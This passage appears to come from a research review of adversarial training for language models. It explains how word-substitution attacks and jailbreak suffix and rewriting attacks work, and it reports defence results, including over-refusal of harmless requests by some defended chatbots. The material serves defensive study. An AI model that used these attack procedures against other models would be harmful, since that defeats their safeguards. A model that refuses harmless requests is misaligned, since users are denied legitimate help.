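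Evidence partly supports the idea that adversarial training helps more with **small task datasets**. Cohen and colleagues found that its benefit on clean text grew as they reduced the training data for two classification tasks. In Razdaibiedina and colleagues' tests with 250 examples, however, R3F also ranked above ordinary fine-tuning, so scarce data favours regularisation in general. How the model is trained may matter just as much. On a small part of Banking77, which sorts customers' questions into 77 types, the adversary added 23.6 points with LoRA, a parameter-efficient method, but only 1.3 with full fine-tuning. The larger gain probably means that the LoRA model had not finished learning the task.

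Pretraining on unlabelled text is a plausible explanation by analogy with robust self-training, but it has not been tested directly. A direct test would apply the same perturbations to one architecture with and without pretraining. Image models can also be pretrained, so a further check would be to test one with comparable pretraining.

The least certain explanation is that **the perturbations stay nearer real data**. Stutz and colleagues' experiments support it for images, but nobody knows the data manifold of token embeddings. Jain and colleagues' finding that noised embeddings stay closest to their own tokens shows only that the noise is smaller than the gaps between words. When Cohen and colleagues plotted sentence embeddings in two dimensions, most texts with a changed word fell inside the region around the original, while many with a changed character fell outside. But a two-dimensional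 plot can place distant points close together, and this one does not test whether distance affects accuracy.

### The controls that would settle the question

A convincing experiment would train the same pretrained model in at least five ways: ordinary fine-tuning, noise with the labelled loss, noise with a consistency penalty, an adversary with the labelled loss, and an adversary with a consistency penalty. It would also need four controls.

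1. **Equal computation.** Ordinary training and noise should get the computing time that the adversary spends on its search, for longer training or more tuning.
2. **Equal tuning.** Each method should get the same number of trials, including trials of perturbation size, and the researchers should choose settings on different data from those they report.
3. **Many seeds.** In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, RTE scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 35 runs per method.
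4. **Matched noise.** One comparison should use noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbation, to show whether direction matters. Another should tune the noise separately, to show whether the search is worth its cost. Both passes of a consistency penalty should use the same dropout mask.

Unstable baselines make the third control especially important. In Razdaibiedina and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning averaged only 71.6% on SciTail, a dataset of science questions, while the flexible version of REPINA averaged 94.8%. SciTail accounted for 85% of the method's total gain across six datasets, even after the researchers removed failed runs.

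The studies from 2025 and 2026 meet only some of these conditions. In *RanAT4BIE*, Chen, Lv and Su (2025) trained models on biomedical texts, using adversarial training on a randomly chosen half of the batches. "Random" in the title refers to this choice, and the experiment did not test random noise. Averaged over four adversarial methods and six datasets, adversarial training on every batch gained 0.6 points over ordinary training, and using it on half the batches gained 0.7. The model evidently does not need an adversary at every update, as Li and Qiu's experiment with a stored perturbation vocabulary had also suggested. The advertised saving in computation of up to 50% is approached only with very long searches, and with one search step it is 25%.

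Even the 0.6-point gain is uncertain. Chen and colleagues list FreeLB's score on CHEMPROT, a dataset of chemical and protein relations, as 81.1 in one table and 79.3 in another. This 1.8-point gap is larger than the average gain from adversarial training on that dataset, and the tables don't show how much scores varied between runs.

*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026), a competition entry, trained models to judge whether an argument is logically valid, regardless of whether its conclusion is believable, while ignoring irrelevant premises. A version with FreeLB and a version with a KL penalty both scored 57.53. This tie doesn't show that an adversary is unnecessary, because the KL penalty compared predictions for a simple and a complex wording of the same argument and so did not test whether random noise could replace the adversary. The FreeLB version also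 had a separate consistency penalty on the two wordings, and its score fell to 45.03 when FreeLB was removed.

The identical scores are not very informative. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test of 190 arguments on which the two tied versions each made one mistake and the version without FreeLB made four. A larger model with the KL penalty scored 100. Without repeated runs, a difference of three mistakes could easily be due to chance.

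Cohen and colleagues came closest to the right design, since they tested ordinary training, noise and several adversaries on the same models. They also reported the variation between runs on BLESS, where the differences on clean text were under one point. But they reported no spread for their SQuAD and TweetQA results, and the adversarial methods used more computation. Their most accurate method on both datasets trained on the worst of several rewordings written by GPT-5.2. They had no control that trained on randomly chosen rewordings, so the method's advantage could come from the extra text alone.

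## 2019–2026: Resistance to deliberate word-substitution attacks

The methods in the last three sections add vectors to embeddings, but a real attacker has to change the text itself. In a word-substitution attack, an algorithm replaces some of the words in a text with similar ones, intended to preserve the meaning for a human reader, until the classifier's prediction changes.

### How the attacks work

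Most of these attacks build the altered text one word at a time:

1. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls.
2. **List substitutes for the most important word.** TextFooler uses the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. PWWS, another attack, uses WordNet, while BAE and BERT-Attack use the predictions of a masked language model.
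3. **Filter them.** The attack discards substitutes that have the wrong part of speech or make the new text score too low on an automatic measure of similarity to the original.
4. **Keep the most damaging substitute** and move on to the next word, until the answer changes or the attack runs out of words.

This greedy search avoids trying every combination of substitutes. With 50 substitutes per word, there are about 1.7 billion ways to change three words in a 44-word news item.

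An attack allowed more substitutes or queries will succeed more often against any model, so success rates are comparable only under the same limits. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) set four limits to compare defences in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. The altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, each word had at most 50 substitutes, and the attack could make at most 50 queries per word of text. The attack could also change up to 30% of the words in AG News, a set of short news items sorted by topic, and up to 10% in IMDB reviews. For texts of average length, these limits allow up to 13 changed words and 2,200 queries on AG News, and up to 20 changed words and 10,400 queries on IMDB.

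### Whether the norm ball contains the substitutions

Whether FreeLB's adversary is strictly stronger than a text-based one, as Zhu and colleagues claimed, depends on the size of the norm ball. Suppose an attacker replaces three words, and each replacement moves that word's embedding by 1.0. The length of the whole change is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert = \sqrt{1.0^2+1.0^2+1.0^2} \approx 1.73$$

which is far outside a ball of radius 0.6. For the ball to contain the altered text, the three embeddings could move by no more than about 0.35 each. Thirteen replacements of the same size would have a length of 3.6.

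The radius of 0.6 is large. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, give the range in FreeLB's original settings as 0.15 to 0.6, and Li and colleagues describe 0.01 as typical. At any of these radii, neither set contains the other, because the ball also includes points that don't correspond to any text.

A small ball may still contain changes that are more harmful than a substitution, because an adversarial perturbation moves the embedding in the worst direction, whereas a substitution moves it toward the new word, whatever direction that is. If those directions were random, a move of length 1.0 in 768 dimensions would typically go only 0.036 in the worst direction, and the most harmful of 50 substitutes would go about 0.08. If the loss were also linear over that distance, a perturbation of length 0.1 would do more damage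 than any of the 50. But a network's loss can be far from linear between two words, and training within a small ball does not control the loss outside it.

### Training on altered text

The most direct defence is to run an attack during training and teach the model to give each altered text its original label. This is slow, because an attack such as TextFooler may need hundreds of forward passes to rank the words of one long review.

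Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a faster attack called A2T. It ranks all the words by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings, which takes a single backward pass. It also stores the list of substitutes in advance and uses a smaller model to check similarity. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. During adversarial training, the model first trains normally for one epoch. In each of the next three epochs, A2T generates altered versions of about 20% of the training texts, and the model trains on these together with the originals.

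For BERT on IMDB, this training cut the A2T attack's success rate from 42.9% to 12.7%. It protected less well against attacks not used in training. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB and from 91.6% to 90.6% on MR (Rotten Tomatoes snippets), but rose from 55.9% to 57.9% on Yelp.

The A2T-trained model looked much more robust when tested on stored examples than when attacked directly. Yoo and Qi collected IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary model, and the A2T-trained model classified 94.0% of them correctly. When TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained model directly, it still succeeded 66.0% of the time by finding new word substitutions that fooled the model.

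Clean accuracy rose slightly on three of four datasets, for example from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB. It fell on all four when a masked language model supplied the substitutes, with the largest drop on SNLI, from 90.3% to 87.9%. Yoo and Qi attribute this to these substitutes being more likely to change the meaning, which makes some training labels wrong.

### Training over the region between synonyms

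A2T trains on only a few of a text's possible variants. Another approach encloses all of a word's substitutes in a continuous region and searches that region with gradients. The shape of the region matters, as the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) shows. Suppose a text consists of one word with the embedding (0.4, 0.2), and the attacker may replace it with a word at (0.1, 0.3) or one at (0.5, −0.1). The margin is 2 for the original word and 1.5 and 1.1 for the substitutes, so neither substitute can fool the classifier.

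| Region around the word | Lowest margin in the region |
|---|---|
| The three actual words | 1.10 |
| Ball of radius 0.1 | 1.50 |
| Smallest ball around the original word that contains both substitutes | 0.42 |
| Smallest upright box that contains all three words | −0.10 |
| Triangle with the three words as its corners | 1.10 |

The small ball does not contain the real worst case. The larger ball and the box contain it, but also contain points that are worse than any word. The triangle is exact here because a linear function on a triangle always reaches its lowest value at a corner.

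The triangle is an example of a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a set of points. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, used convex hulls in a method called ASCC. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the substitutes' embeddings:

$$\hat v=\sum_j w_j\,v_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

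Here $v_j$ is the embedding of substitute $j$, and the original word counts as one of the substitutes. The inner maximisation searches for the most harmful weights $w_j$. Since a blend of several words is not a word, ASCC also penalises the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one word has all the weight. The model then learns to keep its prediction on the perturbed text close to its prediction on the original. In one experiment, a stronger entropy penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

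Dong and colleagues used two small networks, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), to compare the regions on IMDB. The figures in the table are accuracy under attack. The genetic attack combines and mutates a population of altered texts.

| Training | LSTM, genetic | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, genetic | CNN, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| Norm ball | 20.1% | 11.7% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
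| Box | 64.7% | 59.6% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

The norm ball gives some protection, but far less than regions built from the actual substitutes. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) describes DNE, which also uses convex hulls. DNE draws random points from a hull widened to include the neighbours of a word's neighbours, then uses gradients to search for the worst point nearby.

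DNE and ASCC both need a list of substitutes, and they lose much of their advantage when the attacker uses a different list. Li and colleagues tested this with BERT on AG News, using the TextFooler attack. Accuracy under attack was 44.9% for DNE and 39.0% for ASCC when the defence and the attacker used the same list, and 28.7% and 28.2% when they used different lists. ASCC also lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 94.5% to 92.3% on AG News and from 92.1% to 87.8% on IMDB.

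### Guarantees from interval bounds

None of these methods proves that an attack will fail. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained models that come with such a proof. A typical IMDB review had about $10^{31}$ permitted variants in their experiments, too many to check one by one, so they used interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for every number in the network.

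The calculation starts with the box. In the example above, the first coordinate of the embedding lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second between −0.1 and 0.3. Both weights are positive, so the lowest and highest possible margins are

$$3(0.1)+4(-0.1)=-0.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3(0.5)+4(0.3)=2.7$$

In a deeper network, these ranges become the inputs to the next layer, and so on up to the loss. If the lower limit on the margin is positive, no permitted combination of substitutions can change the answer. The example fails this test although all three words are safe, because the lower limit combines the first coordinate of one word with the second coordinate of another.

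Training can make the bounds tighter. Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper limit on the loss:

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\kappa\,\overline{L}(\theta,x,y)$$

Here $\overline L$ is the upper limit, and $\kappa$ increases during the early epochs while the boxes grow from single points to full size. The model also learns a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that the boxes fit more closely around the substitutes. Without this layer, Jia and colleagues could certify at most 52.2% of IMDB development reviews.

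| CNN on IMDB | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Training on random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Training on interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of reviews on which no permitted substitution works must lie between the two figures in each row. For the last model, those figures differ by less than one point. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over 3 hours.

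Training for the guarantee lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The IMDB model classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, and making it larger did not help. Each epoch took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. The loss of accuracy may depend on the task and the permitted changes, since *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) reports that a similar method gave clean accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training.

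The bounds also loosen with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they became too loose to certify anything for BERT. The paper's own method certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews.

A certificate covers only the listed substitutes, which in Jia and colleagues' experiments were up to eight neighbours per word. Merging all neighbouring words into one group would make a model immune to these substitutions, but chains of neighbours can connect words with opposite meanings. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would be in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

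### FreeLB without its norm bound

Li and colleagues gave the defences synonym lists that differed from the attackers' and tested every defence with the same attacks. Norm-ball methods need no list, so this change did not affect them. Li and colleagues also tried a variant called FreeLB++, which leaves out the projection and takes more search steps (30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB, instead of the usual two or three). The table shows results for BERT on AG News, with accuracy under attack on 1,000 test texts in the last three columns.

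| Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Adding attacked texts to the training data | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
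| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

FreeLB++ has the highest clean accuracy in the table and the best results against TextFooler and TextBugger, which also makes spelling changes. Against BERT-Attack, it does no better than FreeLB, and the best result comes from RanMASK, which hides random words in many copies of a text and combines the predictions. On IMDB, FreeLB++ raised accuracy from 10.3% to 45.3% under TextFooler, from 5.8% to 39.9% under BERT-Attack, and from 92.1% to 93.2% on clean text.

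A separate experiment on AG News varied the norm bound. The attack columns again give accuracy under attack.

| Norm bound | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| None | 95.2% | 45.2% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

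Li and colleagues concluded that both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rise as the bound increases. The table supports this for accuracy under TextFooler, but FreeLB's clean accuracy was half a point lower without a bound than with the smallest one.

The last two rows are identical, presumably because the search took too few steps, and too short ones, to move a perturbation beyond 1. If a typical substitution moves an embedding by about 1.0, even these perturbations were too short to reach most texts with several changed words. PGD gained most of its protection between radii of 0.01 and 0.1, where the ball would not contain even one such substitution. Embedding-space training can help even when its perturbations don't reach the attacked texts, perhaps because a model that is flatter near the original text also changes more slowly further away.

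FreeLB++'s ordinary accuracy peaked at 5 steps and its accuracy under attack at 30, and each declined with more steps. This fits the earlier evidence that small perturbations suit ordinary accuracy, but ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack conflicted only mildly here. Even with 30 steps, FreeLB++ was more accurate on unaltered news than standard BERT.

Li and colleagues also showed that a defence can look strong because it gives the attack too little information. SAFER classifies many copies of a text, each with random synonyms swapped in, and combines the results. Accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when SAFER averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it counted one vote per copy, although clean accuracy was the same. Most attacks are guided by small falls in the model's confidence, and a vote count often doesn't change until the predictions for several copies change. An attack designed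 for voting might do much better, so Li and colleagues recommended averaging the scores when testing a defence.

### Embedding-space training that made an attack easier

Altinisik and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about embedding perturbations. They trained BERT on IMDB and MR with three families of methods: ordinary data augmentation, input-space training and embedding-space training, and then measured the success rates of four attacks (TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO).

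| Training | MR, clean accuracy | MR, TextFooler success | MR, average success | IMDB, clean accuracy | IMDB, TextFooler success | IMDB, average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.27% | 82.1% | 62.0% | 93.49% | 80.6% | 63.8% |
| Back-translation | 84.96% | 72.8% | 56.5% | 93.44% | 45.9% | 41.6% |
| A2T | 83.58% | 77.9% | 56.1% | 92.59% | 86.5% | 59.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 84.61% | 79.3% | 56.1% | 92.63% | 72.8% | 52.6% |
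| PGD on embeddings | 86.59% | 87.8% | 60.5% | 93.80% | 94.7% | 66.2% |

Training with PGD on embeddings gave the highest clean accuracy but made TextFooler more successful on both datasets. Training on text altered by A2T or BERT-Attack lowered both the average attack success rate and clean accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy to substitutions that change a text's meaning but not its training label.

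The gain in clean accuracy on MR amounts to about 14 more correctly classified sentences in a test set of just over 1,000, and the results include no measure of variation between runs. But models trained on either dataset also became more accurate on Yelp reviews, by 0.9 points after training on IMDB and 1.1 after training on MR.

Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, involves no adversary. On IMDB, it barely changed clean accuracy and gave the lowest average attack success rate, possibly because long reviews allow many different paraphrases, as Altinisik and colleagues suggest. As with clean accuracy, varied training data may provide some of the benefit that researchers attribute to searching for a worst case.

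Input-space training was by far the slowest. Four epochs on IMDB took 79 minutes with ordinary training, 158 with PGD on embeddings, 211 with back-translation and 1,601 with A2T. On MR, the times were 38, 69, 66 and 449 minutes.

Altinisik and colleagues also examined individual neurons to look for the source of the gain in ordinary accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT to label words with their parts of speech, found the neurons most closely associated with each label, and checked whether the words that activated those neurons most strongly had that label. For adjectives, 2 of 15 words matched after ordinary training and 6 of 10 after PGD training. Across the eight labels in their table, the match rate rose from 46% to 66%.

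They concluded that more specialised neurons explain the better generalisation, but the evidence is weak. The match for past-tense verbs fell from 5 out of 5 to none. A classifier that used only the ten highest-ranked neurons improved slightly with PGD, from 34.2% to 35.3%. The analysis also used models trained to label parts of speech, so it doesn't show what changed in the sentiment models whose accuracy had risen.

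### Why the two studies disagree

Altinisik and colleagues limited their training perturbations to a length of 0.003 and took three search steps. Word substitutions can produce much larger changes. Three substitutions that each move an embedding by 1.0 produce a combined change nearly 600 times as long. SMART's perturbations were about as small as Altinisik's and also raised clean accuracy, so perturbations of this size would be expected to improve clean accuracy without giving much protection against attack.

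*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a third set of results, using complete test sets and the attacks' standard settings. The table compares TextFooler's success rate in the three studies.

| Study and dataset | Training | Limits on the perturbation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, IMDB | FreeLB++ | no norm bound, 10 steps | 88.8% | 51.0% |
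| Li and colleagues, IMDB | PGD | settings from the original papers | 88.8% | 72.3% |
| Altinisik and colleagues, IMDB | PGD | 0.003, 3 steps | 80.6% | 94.7% |
| Altinisik and colleagues, MR | PGD | 0.003, 3 steps | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, MR | PGD | default settings | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, MR | FreeLB | default settings | 93.8% | 91.5% |

Different attack limits explain some of the differences in reported robustness. Li and colleagues let an attack change at most a tenth of the words in an IMDB review, while Altinisik and colleagues describe no common cap on changed words or queries. A defence's effect is easier to see under a strict cap, because an attack that can keep changing words will eventually fool almost any of these models.

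Neither size nor limits explains why TextFooler became more successful in Altinisik and colleagues' experiments. A tiny perturbation should at worst have no effect. The same models resisted the A2T attack better than ordinary BERT did, with its success rate falling from 33.8% to 20.9% on MR and from 59.5% to 43.0% on IMDB. A2T chooses words by their embedding gradients, which embedding-space training alters, while TextFooler uses only the model's outputs. Training may therefore have made the gradients less informative without making the answers more stable. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the results for BAE, which also uses only outputs, are mixed.

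Differences in training may also matter, because two studies of A2T got different results. Yoo and Qi reported that A2T training cut the A2T attack's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 12.7%, whereas Altinisik and colleagues found a fall from 59.5% to only 51.1%. On MR, clean accuracy rose by 0.2 points in the first study and fell by 1.7 in the second. The claim that input-space training always lowers clean accuracy is therefore no better supported than the claim that embedding-space training makes attacks easier.

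On balance, the evidence suggests that embedding-space training gives limited protection if the perturbations are large enough. Even with FreeLB++, TextFooler changed the model's answer on about half of the texts it attacked.

### When the altered text deserves a new label

In all these figures, a changed answer counts as a mistake, even if the attack changed the correct label. Suppose an attack alters 100 film reviews and reverses the real sentiment of 50. A model that never changes its answer would have 100% accuracy under attack despite being wrong about half of the altered reviews, while a reader who judged every altered review correctly would score 50%.

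This is plausible, since people judged that only about half of the attacked SST-2 sentences in the TCAB collection had kept their original label. If the same share applied to Wang and colleagues' experiment on SST-2, only about 47 points of TextFooler's 93% success rate against ordinary BERT would be genuine mistakes. This estimate is rough because TCAB used a mixture of attacks.

The ranking of models can change too. Yoo and Qi found that substitutes from a masked language model fooled RoBERTa more often than BERT on IMDB, succeeding in 81.5% of attacks on RoBERTa and 76.6% on BERT. They suspected that RoBERTa was better at language understanding and had correctly changed its predictions when the substitutions changed the meaning. For the same reason, a defence that makes a model less sensitive to word changes will usually appear to improve its resistance to attack, whether or not those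 changes should have altered its predictions.

Automatic filters only partly solve this problem. Li and colleagues kept TextFooler's original similarity threshold of 0.84, although Morris and colleagues had needed tighter limits to satisfy human judges. Jia and colleagues based their substitutes on an earlier attack, after people had judged that its altered texts kept their labels. They also used a language model to exclude nonsensical substitutions and did not allow an attack to replace the same word twice, since repeated replacement lets the meaning drift.

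The human-checked sentences of Adversarial GLUE largely avoid this problem, but they are a fixed set, and Yoo and Qi's stored reviews showed how much such a set can overstate a new model's resistance to attack. A better test would attack each defended model afresh and count its mistakes against human labels for the altered texts. No comparison of defences in this section did both.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

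Wang and colleagues' own defence, PURE, uses no adversarial examples. It changes the vectors that the encoder produces for the tokens of each text. If $X$ is now the matrix of these vectors, with one row per token, PURE finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for most of their size and removes it:

$$X \leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

For two tokens with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), that direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only the difference between the tokens remains. PURE then combines the tokens with a form of attention that has no trainable weights, and the whole model is fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The method is based on the idea that attackers exploit the few directions that dominate an encoder's output.

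The table gives results for BERT-base on SST-2. Wang and colleagues measured training time on MRPC, relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 6.3% | 1.0 |
| FreeLB | 92.2% | 10.8% | 2.6 |
| PGD | 91.2% | 12.6% | 3.3 |
| DNE | 86.7% | 10.9% | 2.5 |
| PURE | 90.9% | 30.4% | 1.2 |

PURE protected much better than FreeLB with less computation, but lost about one point of clean accuracy. The comparison did not include FreeLB++, which had beaten FreeLB by 20 points under TextFooler on AG News.

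The explanation based on dominant directions is also incomplete. Removing the main direction without the new attention step gave only 10.3% accuracy under TextFooler, slightly less than FreeLB. PURE finds the direction with a fast, randomised approximation, and replacing this with an exact calculation lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC. Wang and colleagues think the randomness makes the model harder to attack. If so, some of the protection may resemble that of voting in SAFER, and an attacker might get around it by repeating each query and averaging the scores. The experiments used attacks from before 2021, which do not adapt to the defence in this way.

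Abouzaid and colleagues built a hybrid defence for LLaMA-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter text generator. It combines PURE with two models that can refuse to answer. One refuses when the probabilities for the first word of its answer are spread too widely, and the other was trained to mark its answers as sure or unsure. A small network chooses which of the three models handles each question, based on 31 features of the input and the models.

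FreeLB was one baseline, run with three search steps and radii of 0.15 to 0.6. The tests covered fact-checking (FEVER), questions that need several facts (HotpotQA), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and social situations (SIQA). The first three columns of figures give accuracy under attack. The hybrid's published accuracy counts only the questions it answered, so the last column multiplies it by the share of questions answered.

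| Dataset | No defence | FreeLB | Hybrid, answered questions only | Hybrid, refused | Hybrid, correct answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 24.5% | 67.3% | 89.4% | 81.1% | 16.9% |
| HotpotQA | 51.0% | 43.8% | 79.9% | 90.0% | 8.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 48.0% | 22.1% | 87.2% | 86.5% | 11.8% |
| SIQA | 40.6% | 65.0% | 94.1% | 96.8% | 3.0% |

The hybrid works mainly as an attack detector. On CommonsenseQA it refused fewer than 0.1% of unaltered questions but 86.5% of attacked ones, which is useful when a refusal is better than a wrong answer. Comparing the two accuracy figures directly puts FreeLB at a disadvantage because it answers every question.

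On its own, FreeLB raised accuracy under attack on FEVER and SIQA but lowered it on HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA, although it improved clean accuracy on all four. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute the mixed results under attack to the mismatch between continuous perturbations in training and word changes in the attack. Some of the inconsistency may come from the measurements, since the undefended model's accuracy on HotpotQA was higher under attack (51.0%) than on unaltered questions (44.0%). Abouzaid and colleagues left for future work attacks designed to defeat the whole hybrid system, including the network that chooses between the models.

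## 2024–2026: Embedding perturbations in large generative models and text scorers

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, and a small perturbation should not change the correct one. A chatbot writes free text, and most requests have many good answers, so there is no single label to preserve. Researchers who apply adversarial training to chatbots therefore specify a behaviour, usually that the model should decline a harmful request even after an attacker has reworded it or added text to it.

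Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) asked in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* whether training on embedding perturbations can protect this behaviour against attacks made of real text.

### A two-part objective

In their method, CAT, each harmful training request comes with a refusal $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The inner search looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely, with a separate limit for each token $i$:

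$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta)$$

The weight update then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Big[-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(y\mid X+\delta^*)+\tfrac12\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta^*)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid X)\Big]$$

The first term (the "toward" loss) makes the refusal more likely, and the second (the "away" loss) makes the harmful answer less likely. The third (the utility loss) is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. Training uses seven of these conversations for every harmful request.

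| | Classification | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that the search perturbs | all training texts | harmful requests only |
| Desired output | each text's own label | one fixed refusal |
| Goal of the search | make the correct label less likely | make one harmful answer more likely |
| Extra penalty on a wrong output | none | the away loss |
| Training on unaltered text | optional, with the same texts | essential, with separate texts |

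With two labels, making the correct one less likely is the same as making the wrong one more likely. Free text allows many possible answers, so the perturbation that makes $\hat y$ most likely may not be the one that makes a refusal least likely. Therefore, only the away loss is a true minimax objective.

The away loss also has no lower limit, because the logarithm keeps falling as the harmful answer becomes less likely. In preliminary runs this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore flattened the toward and away losses beyond a cut-off.

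The utility loss rules out the shortcut of refusing every request, which would give perfect results on the harmful ones. A classifier has no equivalent shortcut, because always giving the same label would fail on training examples with other labels.

Perturbing only harmful requests also removes the main theoretical reason to expect better ordinary performance. The gradient penalty in the minimax objective smooths the model around the perturbed texts, but ordinary performance depends on other texts.

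A second method, CAPO, replaces the ordinary conversations with a comparison to the original model $\theta_0$:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid X+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta^*)}-\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid X)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid X)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. At this target, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's probability under attack is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times what it was in the original model without an attack. The loss rises again if $h$ exceeds 2, which discourages the model from moving too far.

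### Less vulnerable and somewhat less useful

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using LoRA and ten search steps. They describe perturbation radii of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, but list 30% in the settings for two of the CAT models.

CAT and CAPO mainly save computation. R2D2, an earlier method that searches for real token sequences during training, needs about 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example, while CAT and CAPO need 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 takes about 299 times as many passes as CAPO and 708 times as many as CAT, partly because it uses larger batches and more updates.

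In the table, the suffix attack appends tokens chosen with the help of gradients, and the rewriting attack uses another language model to rephrase the request repeatedly. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | Suffix attack success | Rewriting attack success | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
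|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 27.5% | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 15% | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 40% | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100% |
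| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 87.5% | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 10% | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 42.5% | 0% | 43.2 | 6.27 | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 43.0 | 6.04 | 95% |
| R2D2 (from Mistral-7B) | 0% | 60% | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5% |

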